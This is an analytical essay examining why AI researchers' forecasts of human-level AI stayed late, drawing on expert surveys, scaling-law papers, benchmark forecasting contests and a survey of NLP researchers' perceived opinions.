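One reading is that researchers were more open in a confidential questionnaire than their field's public statements suggested, perhaps because a norm discouraged them from voicing views that sounded foolish. But this compares different people, and famous researchers made most of the public statements. Grace (2017) noted in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a collection of quotations cannot show how opinion is distributed, because readers don't know how many other eminent people there are or how publishers chose whom to quote. This applies to quotations from dismissive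 researchers as much as to those from worried ones. Seniority alone probably doesn't explain why famous researchers were dismissive, since senior respondents gave much the same dates as junior ones.

More than half of the survey respondents who answered the question thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Given how widely the forecasts varied, many of them must have been mistaken. One would expect this under pluralistic ignorance, but also if researchers had never discussed the matter, with or without a norm to stop them.

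In another question, 74 people described the misunderstandings they thought lay behind public concern about AI risk. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is, and two said that people overestimate it. The first complaint was also common in public dismissals of that concern, so some respondents evidently believed it in private.

The other reading is that most respondents had no settled view. That would explain why the dates changed so much with the wording and format of the questions, and why people who knew the same research gave such different answers. A third of the respondents had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive, although 39% had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *How well can we actually predict the future*, Grace herself called direct questions about the date "probably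 pretty uninformative". She still thought that more researchers would give early dates if human-level AI were very close, so she treated their answers as weak evidence.

These readings are compatible, since a person with no estimate of their own may well give whatever answer sounds respectable, as Yudkowsky argued. But if a norm had favoured one late date, the answers should have clustered around it, and they ranged from the next two decades to beyond the end of the century. A norm about what researchers said publicly would not have required such clustering, because it could silence people without making them agree. However, it cannot explain why asking about occupations added 77 years to the forecast, while the lack of a settled view can. The lack of a settled view is therefore the better explanation of the 2016 numbers. A norm about speech plausibly contributed too, but the survey could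 not test this because it did not compare what the same researchers said in public and in private.

If respondents in 2016 had little basis for their forecasts, someone who said "45 years" then could say "25 years" later without giving up a firm belief.

Respondents had more definite views about what had driven recent progress. The team asked some of them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen only fivefold over the previous ten years, when it had actually fallen twentyfold. The median answer was that AI would have made 50% less progress. The median was also 50% when people imagined half as much progress in algorithms, and 30% when they imagined half as much effort by researchers. Only about 60 or 70 people answered each of these questions, but their answers suggest they thought computing power was important. The survey had no question about whether much larger models of a similar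 design would keep improving, and respondents could have credited cheaper computing with past gains without expecting that.

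## 2017 to 2021: scaling results appear and the forecasts barely move

Eighteen months after the 2016 survey, researchers at Baidu published measurements of how much neural networks improve when they get larger and train on more data. In late 2019, a new survey of machine learning researchers found almost the same forecast date for human-level AI as in 2016. OpenAI measured the effect of scale more precisely for language models in early 2020 and announced GPT-3 that May.

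### Measuring the value of more data

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They started each kind of model on a small slice of its data, then roughly doubled the slice each time and let the model grow with it. The work took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

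In each of the four fields, the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. The error was proportional to the amount of data raised to a power between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation the power was about −0.13, so each doubling cut the error by 8 or 9%, and halving it took more than 200 times as much data. Andrew Ng therefore had a point when he complained about how much text translation programs needed. But because the improvement was steady, a company could work out in advance how much a given amount of extra data would reduce the error.

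Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. A design that cut translation errors by 10% helped about as much as 2.3 times the data, whatever amount the team started with. Hestness and colleagues noted that people already widely believed more data and larger models should help. They showed that the gains were predictable, whereas progress in design often depended on "unreliable epiphany".

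In *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers tend to build their own knowledge into their programs because they work as if the available computation were fixed. This helps within a single project, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods eventually win. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, the examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and Sutton thought the field had not fully absorbed the lesson, largely because people find it more satisfying to succeed through their own understanding of a problem.

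Sutton accused researchers of a bias about methods. Someone could accept his argument and still expect human-level AI in 2060, because it does not include an estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also disputed the lesson in *A Better Lesson* (2019), six days after its publication.

### The scaling law for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, focused on language models, whereas the Baidu team had studied scaling more broadly. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured each model's loss.

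Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Researchers average this over a large sample of text. An average loss of 2.3 is as bad as guessing among ten equally likely tokens every time.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss was proportional to C to the power of about −0.05, where C is the training computation. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10 to the power of −0.05 is about 0.89. The table applies this law to a model that starts with a loss of 2.3.

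| Computation | Loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 2.30 | 10 |
| 10 times as much | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| 100 times as much | 1.83 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.63 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 1.15 | 3.2 |

The law applies when developers divide computation well between a larger model and more text. Under that condition, it held over a hundred-million-fold range of computation, and the shape of the model hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it must eventually, because loss cannot fall below zero.

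GPT-3 tested the January 2020 scaling law well outside the range researchers had measured. Its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day by a computer performing a million billion operations a second. For that much training, the law gives a loss of 1.76. Gwern put the loss at about 1.73, using a curve fitted to the GPT-3 models.

Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but this seems to compare GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) with GPT-3's in natural-logarithm units (1.73). In natural-logarithm units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Under the scaling law, halving it would have taken a million times the computation.

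### Why the law did not predict abilities

A model with a loss a quarter lower could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples, which the scaling law had not predicted. Loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, and most of that text is easy to predict. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, yet always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing at random, would lower a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model can therefore gain or lack a skill while its loss hardly changes.

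Gwern argued that models learn the most important skills last. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar, and the remaining errors take common sense and reasoning to fix. If so, small improvements at low loss could matter more than large ones earlier. This was a plausible reason to expect new abilities, but it did not let anyone predict which ones would appear or when. Gwern asked whether anybody knew what a further fall in loss would bring and answered "Not that I know of". By December 2020 almost no researcher had publicly predicted what specific things models with a trillion parameters or more would be able to do.

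The charge that researchers failed to foresee what scaling would do covers both falling loss and new abilities. Anyone who read the papers could have expected loss to keep falling, at least for a while, but even the believers in scaling couldn't foresee the abilities. Sceptics can fairly be blamed for being confident that new abilities would not appear, since they had no better way of knowing than the believers did.

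### Computation and money

A forecaster could also misjudge how much computation anyone would pay for. Gwern's rough calculation, which the essay called irresponsible, shows how much this matters. It assumes that a person predicts text with about half of GPT-3's loss. By the scaling law, a model would need about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation to match that. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every 3.4 months, as they had in the 2010s, one would reach that size in 2027. If developers instead waited for the price of computation to fall, the run would cost about $1 billion in 2038, down from around $10 trillion in 2020.

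Both dates assume the same scaling law, and they differ by eleven years only because they make different assumptions about how much people are willing to spend. The figure for human performance is a guess, and predicting text as well as a person is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Still, both dates are decades earlier than the survey medians, and a researcher who trusted the law and thought that predicting text was most of the problem would have had reason to give an earlier date.

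Money was not yet the obstacle to larger models. GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million to train and used only about twice the computation of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Gwern, one of the strongest advocates of scaling, thought that models with trillions of parameters were affordable at $10 million to $100 million, but expected few organisations to change course, much less start an arms race. Five months after GPT-3 came out, nobody had published a comparable model. Two years after it came out, Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own and that DeepMind and Google Brain were making scale a priority, which was more investment than he had expected.

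Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of what technology companies will spend, so a mistake about spending is weak evidence against their technical judgment. The surveys collected only dates and probabilities, so we can't tell how much of a late forecast came from misjudging spending and how much from misjudging the technology.

### Who bet on scaling

Gwern published *The Scaling Hypothesis* on 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out, and kept adding to it. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its data. By Gwern's account, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI believed this. DeepMind had Google's money, and OpenAI had little chance of beating it with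 the same methods. OpenAI bet on scale and set up a for-profit arm to pay for the computation.

Gwern attributes a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, which supposedly thought that researchers still had to invent the right algorithms one at a time, and that each would then scale. Gwern estimated that this approach would need another decade or two, which would put human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. If that is right, a person could reject the strong hypothesis and still expect human-level AI long before 2060. So evidence that researchers doubted scaling is not evidence that they expected human-level AI to come late, or the reverse.

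The people who bet on scale did not know that it would work. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that when the company set out to play the video game Dota 2, people said that existing reinforcement learning had no chance. Some of OpenAI's own staff had wondered whether the approach was a dead end, and it was "a big surprise" to them that existing methods worked so well at a larger scale. A company that was likely to lose by conventional means could sensibly gamble on scale even if it thought the odds were poor. OpenAI's success shows that the hypothesis was worth testing, but not that a well-informed outsider in 2019 should have thought it probable.

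### What the sceptics said

Many sceptics objected to the cost. Training GPT-3 cost as much as employing several researchers for a year, and a model a hundred times larger seemed absurd to them. They thought the field should look for efficient methods instead. That may have been good advice for a university department, but it was a poor basis for a forecast, because what academics could not afford was a small expense for Google. Gwern noted that nearly all large models came from companies and suspected academics of envy. People who cannot take part in a line of research do have a motive to underrate it.

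There were also doubts about whether the trend would continue. Before GPT-3, Gwern too had thought that gains from scale were starting to shrink in the models of 2019 and early 2020, the largest of which had 17 billion parameters. Models might have needed more text than exists, or a different design, to learn to reason. These were reasonable worries about a trend that nobody could explain, and only training a larger model could settle them. Those who expected the trend to continue also made mistakes. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computation on larger models and little of it on more text. By 2022, revised scaling laws, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, implied that the biggest models had trained on too little text for their size.

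A subtler objection was to the trend's value rather than its existence. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, granted that people would make wonderful things with larger models but predicted that these would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or really GPT-2, was not. It expected them to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, with little coming of it. That forecast was wrong, since later models did become good at reasoning, but scale alone may not explain the improvement because developers had by then added other kinds of training. Still, the post gave a testable prediction and reasons for it, which is more than Gwern found in most public criticism of scaling.

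Early reactions to GPT-3 were cool. Critics pointed out that it was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but had made only moderate gains on standard tests, and one review was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Yet within about half a year the GPT-3 paper had won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), one of the two conferences from which the surveys drew their respondents. In 2022 Gwern still thought that the overwhelming majority of researchers had no interest in scaling and that many were hostile to it, an impression that came largely from reading papers and social media. The award suggests that any norm against scaling was too weak to stop the field's judges from honouring its best-known result.

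### The late-2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey by a team that included Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had co-authored the 2016 survey. The team wrote to all 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Most answers came in September and October 2019, but a technical error had left out some questions, so the team sent a corrected version to part of the sample in March 2020. They received 524 responses (20%), of which 289 had usable forecasts of human-level AI. Compared with people who did not reply, respondents were more often academics and PhD students, and their published work was less influential.

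The new respondents forecast the arrival of "human-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is an easier target than the 2016 survey's HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues also sent the original HLMI question to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave answers that the team could match to their earlier ones.

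The team combined forecasts by taking the median of each curve parameter across respondents, instead of averaging the curves. They recalculated the 2016 results the same way, so the 2016 median below is 2058 rather than 2061.

| Group | Chance of human-level AI | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different respondents each time | 10% | 2032 | 2034 |
| Different respondents each time | 50% | 2058 | 2060 |
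| The same 49 people | 10% | 2037 | 2042 |
| The same 49 people | 50% | 2062 | 2076 |

The new respondents' forecasts did not differ significantly from those of 2016. Their target was easier, so their dates should have been earlier if opinion had not changed, and the field may even have become slightly more cautious. Their combined forecast still gave an 18% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and 34% by 2050, so the typical respondent was not one of the people Gwern's essay challenged, who were certain that the chance of AGI in the next few decades was near zero. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 2%, compared with 5% in 2016.

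The 49 are the only group from this period who gave forecasts twice. Their fourteen-year shift could easily have come from chance in so small a group (p = 0.10), and it came entirely from one question format. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who gave dates for fixed probabilities, the median date for a 50% chance moved slightly earlier. The panel shows no sign that researchers who had already considered the question were bringing their forecasts forward.

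### Nearer milestones and a distant goal

The new respondents did expect many narrower tasks sooner. Of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, 13 had earlier combined forecasts in 2019, even though the 2019 survey asked when somebody would achieve the milestone and make it public, while the 2016 survey asked only when it would be feasible.

Part of the change could be a framing effect. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, which were 10, 20 and 50 in the 2016 survey but 1, 5 and 10 in 2019. The other format, which asked when a milestone would reach a given probability, stayed the same, and its answers still shifted a lot. The table shows the median answer in that format for a 50% chance, in years from each survey. Between 14 and 22 people considered each milestone in each survey.

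| Milestone | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 50 | 20 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 12.5 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 15 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 10 | 4 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 5.5 | 10 |

If the predicted dates had not changed, each number would have dropped by about three. The numbers for the mathematics and writing tasks fell much further than that, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may explain the bestseller forecast. A joint test of all the milestones found a significant change by one measure but not by another. The 41 returning respondents who gave milestone forecasts did not move them earlier.

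Forecasts for individual milestones can move earlier without changing the forecast for human-level AI, because HLMI requires every task and its date depends on the hardest ones. Progress in language, for example, does not help robots fold laundry. But the 2016 respondents expected AI to take almost as long to prove publishable theorems as to reach HLMI, and by 2019 the theorem forecast was about 12 years earlier. If mathematics had been one of the last obstacles, the HLMI forecast should have moved earlier too, unless respondents now thought that something else would take just as long.

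Another possibility is that people did not connect the milestones with human-level machine intelligence. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a person's forecasts for the two. The test is weak because each person considered only three milestones, but the result fits the view that many researchers had no settled opinion about human-level machine intelligence. They could revise their forecasts for tasks they understood and keep giving a familiar answer to the larger question.

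Forecasters may also have under-reacted, revising their forecasts by less than the evidence warranted and having to revise them again later. This would explain why the long-run date stayed the same in 2019 and jumped in 2023, but not why the forecasts of the 49 people moved to later dates, if they moved at all.

It is also unclear whether respondents were too cautious about the near term. Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 forecasts that about four milestones should have been reached by January 2022, and two had been. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one had been reached. Chance could easily explain both differences. But the team counted only public achievements, and thought language models might already be able to write a good history essay or answer factual questions, though nobody had tested these abilities in the form the survey specified.

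The survey's timing limits what we can conclude from its flat median. Most respondents answered before the scaling laws came out, and all answered before GPT-3. They could have known about the Baidu measurements, Sutton's essay and GPT-2, which together were suggestive but left plenty of room for doubt. The 2022 ESPAI median, also 2060, is harder to excuse because GPT-3 had been out for two years by then.

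## 2021 to 2022: missed benchmark forecasts and a poll of perceived opinion

In 2021 nobody could check whether human-level AI would arrive in 2060, but forecasts of the next year's test scores could be checked quickly. That August Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, published the results of a contest to collect such forecasts, and within a year language models had far outscored them. In 2022 one project had AI specialists compete with people who had proven forecasting records, and another asked language researchers to give their own opinions and guess what their colleagues thought.

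### The MATH and MMLU contest

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Steinhardt's group picked four and asked for forecasts of the best score any model would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems that the model must answer without a list of choices. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from high school, college and professional exams. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth benchmark used CIFAR-10 images slightly altered to fool the model.

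The group collected forecasts through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Sixty to seventy people took part, most of them generalists and not machine learning researchers. Each gave probabilities for a range of scores, and Hypermind paid them by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by stating their true probabilities. Each benchmark had a pool of only $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per year.

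| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score | Inside the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would miss on two or more of them about 5% of the time. But a better language model raises scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses may have a single cause. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence of poor calibration than the number of misses.

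The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected about 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. On the day the 2022 forecasts came due, Google announced that its language model Minerva had scored 50.3%, so models had improved almost as much in one year as the forecasters had expected in four. The 2022 forecast would have looked much more accurate if Google had announced the result a day later.

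Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give, which may have made their intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have kept his MMLU forecast from missing, but he was 90% sure that it would not have done so for his MATH forecast. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score without such limits. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning the group thought there was only about a 25% chance that models would beat that score by 2026.

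Forecasters had reason to be more uncertain at the time. Only a couple of language models had attempted MATH, and a first score on a new test is a poor guide to the next one. As one reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out, the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. That precedent was reason to give a high MATH score more than a tiny probability, though not to expect one.

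### What machine learning researchers expected

No representative group of researchers registered forecasts in the 2021 contest, so the evidence about them is indirect. The paper that introduced MATH, a dataset built by Steinhardt's group, reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. It concluded that if the trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. At least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the Hypermind forecasters expected and wrote that their figures for 2025 and beyond seemed "wild".

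After Minerva, Steinhardt concluded that the median machine learning researcher would probably have missed by even more than the forecasters. He reasoned that the forecasters had been more optimistic than he was, and he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. This is plausible, but it relies on one researcher's impression of what others thought.

The paper's warning about algorithms was partly right. Minerva was larger than GPT-3, but Google had also trained it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. So researchers could have been right that scaling alone would not be enough and still have badly misjudged how soon the other improvements would come.

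Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time, but that the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts level with those of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and put Hypermind's last. He also changed his mind about experts, and now thought his earlier low opinion of them had come from "informal hallway conversations", whereas these forecasts were formal and carried some reward for being right.

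Sarma and colleagues take this to mean that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the evidence is weak, since it consists mainly of one researcher's answers to two questions, as Steinhardt himself stressed. His remark about hallways matters more for the case against the field. Much of the evidence that researchers dismissed human-level AI comes from panel discussions and interviews, where people may speak less carefully than they would when giving a forecast that will be scored.

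An analysis of Metaculus forecasts by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a July 2021 review of 64 AI questions whose answers were by then known. The review found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress rather than too little. Some of the same forecasters may have learned to discount hype shortly before progress began to exceed even the hyped predictions. Forecasters still underestimated progress on MATH. The contest's forecast for June 2025 was 52%, but the best score had reached 94.8% by that January, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*. Later forecasters did better, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close to the results.

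### Specialists against superforecasters

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually about geopolitics. According to Sarma and colleagues, a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify superforecasters. They have no career in machine learning to protect, so they should have given earlier dates if the field's norms were what kept its own forecasts late.

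The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some of the prize money went to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, which rewarded good work on questions whose answers were decades away.

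Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than AI experts did. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050. The median AI expert gave 9% and 46%. Another question asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

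The 2022 ESPAI median was also 2060, but for HLMI, which covers every task. A system could pass all four of the tournament's tests and still fall far short of HLMI. So the outsiders were at least as cautious as the machine learning researchers, and probably more so. A norm inside machine learning would not easily explain their caution.

The superforecasters were not fully independent of the field, though. One team's summary of its discussion cited the new AI Impacts median as evidence, so some of them had read the forecasts one would want to compare with theirs. A participant recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before. If researchers had helped to create that impression, their caution could have influenced superforecasters who felt no pressure to be cautious.

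This objection is weaker for the narrower questions, because there was much less published expert opinion to copy. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported how accurate the forecasts were on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that already had answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. "Domain experts" are specialists answering questions in their own field.

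| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Both groups had thought this very unlikely. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the median expert expected $65 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably cost around $60 million.

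In their first-round answers, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva's score of 50.3% was published at about the time they submitted those answers. They raised their forecasts afterwards, and at least one participant cited the failure of Steinhardt's forecasters as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the group's final forecasts were still too low. This looks like under-reaction by people who had good forecasting records and knew about the previous miss.

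### How far to trust the comparison

The tournament's experts were not typical machine learning researchers. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute found it hard to recruit experts, and about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only nine answered the one about advanced AI. These experts were the least likely to follow a norm of dismissing human-level AI, so their better scores cannot show how the field as a whole would have done. If anything, their scores fit the complaint that people who took human-level AI seriously had better judgment.

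But the experts may have done better on AI because specialists expect fast progress in whatever they work on, which would also explain why experts overestimated progress in climate technology even more than superforecasters did. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice as much as superforecasters did, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

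Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both did worse than a rule that extended the current trend and a rule that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about things that rarely happen or change slowly, and such rules tend to do well on these. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk a person saw, from AI or anything else, so the scores do not show that either the worried or the unworried are better judges.

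The quality of the superforecasters' work is also in some doubt. Participants reported careless answers, including one from a person who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and one participant classified as a superforecaster denied being one. These complaints come from a few people, but they make it risky to treat this group as the best that outsiders could do.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance that, by 2070, cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor or had transformed the world as profoundly. The median was 13% for superforecasters and 20% for 23 domain experts. Both figures are lower than the same groups' answers to the question about Bostrom, even though that question concerned 2050. More people answered the 2070 question, but its wording probably matters too, since it resembles the ESPAI question about occupations, which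 also drew very late dates. Good forecasters' views on human-level AI were evidently no more settled than those of machine learning researchers.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much, despite the payments for persuasion. If the participants had been quick to herd, their forecasts should have converged. But many were exchanging slow written comments with strangers they knew only by username, and most researchers care far more about the opinions of close colleagues.

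### Pluralistic ignorance and the NLP survey

Yudkowsky's explanation, pluralistic ignorance, supposes that most researchers misjudge their colleagues' opinions. It requires that many of them take human-level AI seriously and that there is a widespread belief that few others do. A survey can measure both, and knowing what researchers think their colleagues believe helps show whether they bend to those opinions.

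In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language, for their own opinions and their guesses about their colleagues' opinions. They modeled the survey on one of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a field may rest on "what most people think most people think". For each statement, respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, or say that they could not answer. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree or weakly agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the guesses, the team used the midpoint of each band, such as 50% for 40–60%.

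The survey ran in May and June 2022 and ended around the time Minerva appeared. It took about twenty minutes, and the team gave $10 to charity for each person who completed it. Of the 480 people who did, 327 were in the target group, people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of everyone who qualified. Among them, 73% were academics and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main society. More than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter.

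Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the computation and data that could exist this century, would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree. This was the largest gap in the survey, and the table shows it alongside some of the others.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
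|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

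This is pluralistic ignorance, but in the opposite direction from the simple story that researchers doubted scaling because they thought everyone else did. These researchers thought about half of their colleagues had faith in scaling, yet most of them rejected it. If they had adjusted their answers towards what they thought their colleagues believed, the true share with faith in scaling would have been lower than the 17% who agreed.

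On human-level AI itself, respondents estimated their colleagues' views well. Using their own definitions of AGI, about 58% agreed that understanding its development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it. Their guesses about colleagues were split in much the same way, so most did not think that taking AGI seriously would put them in a small minority. At least in this field, and by 2022, researchers seem to have known that opinion was divided.

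The scaling statement is also demanding, so doubt about it is a poor substitute for a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. A person could reject the statement because some problems would need new techniques, and still expect human-level AI within twenty years. Since 57% saw recent large models as steps towards AGI and only 17% thought scaling would be enough, roughly four in ten must have seen the models as progress but doubted that scaling would be enough. Later progress does not settle whether the majority was wrong to reject the statement, because developers combined scale with new training methods.

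### Did academics reject a rival camp's view?

A defender of the norm explanation can answer that people conform to the views of those who review their papers, hire them and eat lunch with them, rather than to the average view of a whole field. An academic who believed that half the field had put too much faith in scaling might have been more eager to show that he or she had not. In that case the norm held within one camp, and the belief that the other camp was large and growing strengthened it.

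Some of the survey's results fit this answer. The strongest correlation between statements in different sections (0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match) was between the views that the field focused too much on scale and that private firms had too much influence. About 82% of academics thought firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to agree that a text-only model could understand language (61% against 31%). Local norms would produce differences like these, and like the gap between North American and Asian respondents in the 2016 survey. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", since some people may have been rejecting a known camp rather than the statement as worded.

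This doesn't prove that the norm came first. Someone with good technical reasons to think scaling was a dead end would naturally resent firms for steering the field towards it. The correlations are moderate, and the team found that researchers did not divide neatly into camps for and against scaling. But the answer does support a revised version of the claim, in which academics partly defined themselves against the big companies rather than being too timid to disagree with sceptical peers.

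The 47% may also partly reflect guesswork, because people who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle. The team mentions this as a possible cause of the errors, and the table supports this, since the true figures run from 17% to 88% while the average guesses stay between 47% and 65%. Guesses about scaling also varied a good deal, so some respondents thought that few of their colleagues believed in it. Perhaps those were the people who conformed, but checking this would require comparing each person's guess with their own answer, which the averages don't allow. Even so, respondents as a group did not perceive the strong consensus against scaling that the simple story depends on.

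*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of forecasts about when computers might have minds of their own, found a misjudgment in the direction that Yudkowsky described, though on a different subject and at a later date. The survey asked participants to predict their own group's answers. Experts on AI research and policy guessed, on average, that their group's median would be 32%, when it was 50%. The group was more open to the prospect than its members expected. Researchers can evidently misjudge their colleagues in either direction, so the gap on scaling may not hold for other questions about AI.

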